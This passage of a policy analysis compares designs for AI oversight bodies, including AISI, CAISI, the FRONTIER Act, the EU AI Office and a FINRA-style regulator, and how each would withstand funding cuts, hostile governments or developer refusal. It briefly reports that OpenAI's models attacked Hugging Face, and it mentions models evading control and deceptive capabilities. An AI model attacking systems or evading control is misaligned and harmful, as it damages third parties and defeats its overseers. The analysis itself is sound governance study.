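| AISI tests | CAISI and private firms | AISI, within commercial and security limits | No |
| CAISI tests | Private firms, except for classified work | CAISI, subject to political instructions | No, though refusal may be risky |

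AISI and CAISI have little leverage over developers by all three measures. Developers could do without AISI's tests far more easily than CVE's users could do without the catalogue. Classified testing gives the institutes their best leverage because it is the service private firms would find hardest to copy, but it is also the hardest for the public to check.

Control of publication would be the easiest of the three to improve. A testing agreement could give a developer two weeks to correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker, but leave the final decision on publication to the institute. The NTSB treats the parties to its investigations in much the same way. When asked about commercial sensitivities, Narayan did not make clear whether a developer can block or delay an AISI report.

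Several of the 2026 proposals include compulsory access, which would remove the threat of refusal. But the FAA does well on all three questions: companies had to use it, had nowhere else to go and could not stop it from publishing. It still lost track of the software on the 737 MAX, because it relied on Boeing's employees to tell it what mattered about the plane.

An AI institute therefore also needs enough of its own experts to design the tests and interpret the results. Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. The institute could avoid the FAA's mistake by paying these experts and deciding their promotions itself, since the 2024 panel found that Boeing's control of salaries still made retaliation possible. Developers' engineers could explain how a model works and correct factual errors, as Boeing's do for the NTSB, but would not help decide whether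 the model is dangerous.

Such an institute would also be more useful to people other than developers. Banks, hospitals and insurers need to know which models are unsafe, much as security teams need to know which software has vulnerabilities. If they used the institute's results when buying AI systems, they would have a practical reason to defend it after the public had lost interest, and they would want it to report unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

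## How the designs proposed in 2026 measure up

Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model, and neither body's existence is protected by law. Several proposals from 2026 would fix at least one of these weaknesses. Members of Congress have drafted competing bills, a committee of British MPs wants a new regulator to work alongside AISI, and the head of Google DeepMind favours a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The EU's AI Office already has compulsory powers.

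### A testing centre with a five-year law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in its text of 16 June, is the proposal closest to CAISI's present form. It would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST and authorize $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously that month, after Jay Obernolte withdrew his amendment for $100 million a year. Roll Call reported that he conceded nobody could yet say how much the center needed, and that he expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

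Testing would stay voluntary. The director would make agreements with developers and test their systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The list of duties does not mention loss of control. A general clause would let the director add work on it, but a later director could drop that work just as easily.

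Other clauses would give the center more standing than it has now. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, has no leader from the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would also have to send Congress a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, so a few legislators would hear about the center even when attention fades.

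The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay each up to the vice president's salary. The center could employ more people at ordinary government pay. For comparison, AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

The bill is weakest on publication. The director may publish an evaluation but does not have to. Anything a developer tells the center stays secret unless the developer agrees to release it, and no federal, state or local government may use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections could persuade companies to share more. But the bill does not distinguish a company's information from the center's own findings, so a developer could argue that a report on its unreleased model discloses something it supplied in confidence.

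All of this would end five years after the bill became law. The effect would probably be milder than the end of the CFATS chemical-site inspections, because CAISI already operates without a statute and could go back to doing so. But it would lose its hiring powers, its place in White House discussions and its special guarantee of secrecy. No clause in the bill preserves that guarantee for information companies have already handed over. Other laws protect trade secrets, but cautious developers might still share less as the end date approached. If the bill became law in January 2027, it would expire in January 2032, about three months into the last budget year for which it authorizes money.

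### A larger bill that lost its agency

Two weeks before that text, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would also have written CAISI into law, with at least 17 duties, including developing ways to label AI-made content, a subject the administration had dropped in 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, private auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked the developers of the most advanced models, with a penalty of $1 million per violation.

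On money and staff, the draft was the strongest of the American proposals. It authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual government scale, and gave it a fairly wide power to charge fees, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

A safety group complained that the bipartisan AI draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while industry critics objected to the audits and to the data developers would have to share.

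Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it asks more of the bigger ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels:

- Every covered developer must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the government.
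- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an outside audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which can see its unredacted records at any time.

If one of these verifiers found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyber-attack without real human oversight, or a model evading control. Once notified, the secretary could suspend use of the model, even inside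 the company, for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 more under a final one. Extending the final order would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. CAISI does not appear in the bill. A single line among the definitions creates the under secretary, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". According to the LessWrong post, the bill authorizes no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and allows it to charge only narrow fees. Yet the under secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days.

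The Chemical Safety Board existed in law for seven years before it had the money to start work, and the same could happen to an AI office. An unstaffed AI office would do more harm than an idle accident board, because nobody else could license the verifiers. The largest developers would then be legally required to hire a licensed verifier when there were none.

The bill also depends heavily on the commerce secretary. Its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a secretary who did not believe in such risks could leave the power unused for years. States could not fill the gap by imposing new requirements for transparency, audits or incident reports. The earlier draft would have blocked state laws for three years, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date for its restrictions on states.

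State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports, and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal government could not stop them if it lost interest. This may be the bill's best protection against a lull in attention, because state attorneys general have already won a ruling against the CFPB's refusal to request its own funding.

The computing threshold could cause trouble sooner, because the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, dangerous models may fall below 10²⁶, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

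| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Center inside NIST | CAISI, inside the Commerce Department | New under secretary of commerce |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | None |
| Access to models | By agreement | Licensed private auditors | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers |
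| Power to stop a model | None | No section on emergency orders | Commerce secretary, for limited periods |
| Effect on state laws | States may not use companies' information to regulate them | Blocks many for three years | Blocks new duties on several subjects |
| Latest known status | Approved in committee, June 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | In committee, September 2026 |

### What the next Congress will inherit

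House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

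The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would establish CAISI in law within NIST and rely on voluntary standards, so it would protect CAISI's existence without adding to its power over companies. Its 2026 version follows Trump's AI plan and the center's new emphasis on innovation, according to *Tech bills of the week*. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, by contrast includes mandatory requirements, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

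Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the present Congress ends, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills usually need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a new AI law would probably need some Republican support as well as Trump's signature.

It is also unclear which committee would write such a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has declined to rule out a special House committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. The choice could affect how long a safety body lasts. A temporary committee might write a strong law and then close, leaving the new body to legislators who had no part in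 creating it. The science committee, which already oversees NIST, would still exist in ten years, but it has less experience regulating companies.

### An adviser and a separate regulator in Britain

The British committee report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, would keep AISI as a technical adviser and give compulsory powers to a separate regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The gaps it listed include the lack of a power to halt deployment and weak safeguards for "irreversible" releases, such as models published for anyone to download, which cannot be recalled.

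If advising and regulating are kept separate, developers may talk more openly to an adviser that cannot fine them, and AISI could criticise the regulator's decisions because it would not have made them. American air accident investigators have a similar freedom. But the regulator would depend on another body for most of its technical knowledge.

The committee did not think domestic law would be enough. It called for a combination of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention on AI safety. It wants Britain to pursue the convention in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. A convention would help because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, which limits what British law can do.

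These are only recommendations. The government normally replies to a committee within two months, and it can reject any of them. Even if it agrees, it may not act. In January 2025 the government agreed with another committee that Britain needed a law on AI and promised to consult on one shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), but it later shelved the bill. In 2024 the same committee had found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models, and had asked the next government to name the companies that refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In January 2026 ministers were still declining to comment on individual companies.

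### What EU law gives the AI Office

The EU has already passed the kind of law that the British committee wants. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, and it can also add individual models that fall below the threshold.

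The Office's powers increase in steps:

1. It can ask a company for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission can tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

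If a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion refused to let anyone examine its model, the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties for a single violation, at $1 million a day, would take more than four years to reach that amount.

The Act also lets people outside the Commission report problems. A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the Office about a model, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. These provisions would be useful after journalists had moved on, because the Office would still hear about problems.

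But the Act does not require the Office to publish its evaluations, or require developers to wait for its approval before releasing a model. The Commission also decides how many people work in the Office and how hard they press companies.

### A regulator that stockbrokers pay for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Almost every firm that trades shares for the public has to join. FINRA gets no money from Congress. Its more than 3,000 member firms pay charges that depend mainly on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume.

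The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules and fees to the SEC, which can block them. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its directors. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop, according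 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

FINRA's funding should hold up well when attention fades, because brokers pay for as long as they do business, but steady funding doesn't guarantee good work. In 2009, a review commissioned by FINRA found that it had received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before it collapsed. Staff had held back partly because they doubted that their rules covered the product he sold. An AI body with a narrow list of dangers to test for could make the same mistake.

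The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of companies. FINRA can lose almost any member without much effect on its budget, but an AI version would depend on a handful of developers. The courts could also limit its powers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably cannot expel a broker before the SEC can review the decision, because a private body should not exercise that much government power unsupervised. An AI body that wanted to block a model would presumably need a federal agency to review the case quickly, and that agency might be slow or short of staff when attention has faded.

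Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, think a body like FINRA could work. But they compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in 2008 partly because the companies they rated were paying them. They also worry about "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually develop conflicts of interest. They would fund decisions about what counts as safe or tested only with non-industry money, and let companies pay for shared testing tools. This would make capture harder, but it would also leave the most sensitive work dependent on governments or charities, whose interest may fade along with the public's.

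### Four designs and four shocks

Four of these designs are developed enough to compare: the House testing center, the British pair of bodies, the EU AI Office and an AI version of FINRA. The FRONTIER Act gives its office no budget, so there is little to say about how a funding cut would affect it.

Suppose each design is in place as proposed, AISI still has no statute of its own, and the AI version of FINRA has reached the stage at which developers must take part. Public attention has faded. Then one of four things happens:

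- A hostile government tries to silence the body.
- The government tries to cut its money by 40%.
- A reorganisation breaks up the department around it.
- The leading developer refuses to cooperate.

For each design, the table shows which of these shocks would probably make it fail each of the five checks for survival in function. These results are inferences from the precedents, not measurements.

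| Check | House testing center | British regulator and AISI | EU AI Office | AI version of FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | None before the law expires | Hostile government | None | None |
| Budget | Hostile government, budget cut | Hostile government, budget cut | Budget cut | None, but refusal in the voluntary stage |
| Staff | Hostile government, budget cut | Hostile government, budget cut | Budget cut | None, but refusal in the voluntary stage |
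| Access to models | Refusal, and perhaps reorganisation | Refusal, if the US government supports the developer | Budget cut, in practice | None, but refusal in the voluntary stage |
| Freedom to publish | Hostile government, refusal | Hostile government, and perhaps reorganisation | Hostile leadership of the Commission | Hostile government, through the SEC |

The House bill would keep the center open under a hostile government, but the commerce secretary could legally replace its director with one who published nothing. The secretary could also let staff leave without replacing them, much as the Trump administration shrank CISA while its statute stayed in force.

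In Britain, a prime minister could close AISI with an announcement and leave the regulator in place. The regulator would keep its legal powers but lose the people who could tell it what a new model can do. Parliament could prevent this by putting both bodies in the same act and giving them the ten-year protection it gave ARIA.

No single national government controls the European Commission, and changing the AI Act takes the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member states. But the Commission could avoid a quarrel with Washington by opening no cases. An AI version of FINRA would employ its own staff, whom a president could not dismiss. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, the president could probably replace the SEC's members, and the new members could block the body's rules.

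If Congress provided the full $20 million a year, **a 40% cut** would leave the House center with $12 million, still more than CAISI gets now. If Congress kept providing $10 million, the cut would leave $6 million. The 15 specially paid experts would use up all of that if each cost $400,000 a year, including benefits and computing.

AISI's budget would fall from £66 million to about £40 million. If it cut staff in proportion, it would go from 250 people to 150, which is still a substantial institute. The EU AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 people before its latest recruitment, and a similar cut would leave about 25. The Office would keep all its legal powers but could investigate fewer companies at once. Some of its staff start on one-year contracts, so the Commission could shrink the unit without dismissing anyone.

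An AI version of FINRA would have no public budget to cut. Its members might still press the board to lower their fees, and few outsiders would notice if they succeeded.

The House bill places the center inside NIST, so a reorganisation that moved it elsewhere would take another law. But the president could leave the center where it is and give its work to another agency. Executive Order 14409 came close to this when it put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to test. A clause protecting the center's functions, like FEMA's, would help it more than a requirement that it stay in NIST.

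AISI has already survived the break-up of its department, although its new place in the Cabinet Office may make it harder to criticise the government's own AI systems. The EU Office's duties belong to the whole Commission and would still apply if the work moved to a new directorate, but a move could scatter a small team of specialists. An AI version of FINRA would be outside the government, so a government reorganisation should barely affect it.

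The House center could do nothing to a developer that stopped sharing models. Other parts of the government might press the company. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents about recent security incidents. But a subpoena for documents is a poor substitute for testing a model, and it tends to come after something has gone wrong.

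A British regulator could fine a company or keep its model off the British market. That might not be enough if the US government told an American developer not to share, and the British market is small enough for a developer to leave. Britain would have more influence if it asked jointly with other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten that have set up institutes like AISI.

The EU is in a stronger position because its market is larger and it can impose fines. A company could challenge a fine in court for years, but a court case does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. Delay would matter more before a release, because the company could launch the model while the Office was still trying to get access.

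Once testing is compulsory, an AI version of FINRA would deal with a developer's refusal to take part better than the other three designs, because a developer that refused a test could not release its model in the United States. During the voluntary stage it would be the weakest of the four, because the largest developer could be paying more than half of the costs and, by leaving, would remove most of the budget as well as a model. Hassabis's plan ends the voluntary stage when the process has proved itself, but developers might say for years that it had not. The founding law could prevent this dispute by setting a date for participation to become compulsory.
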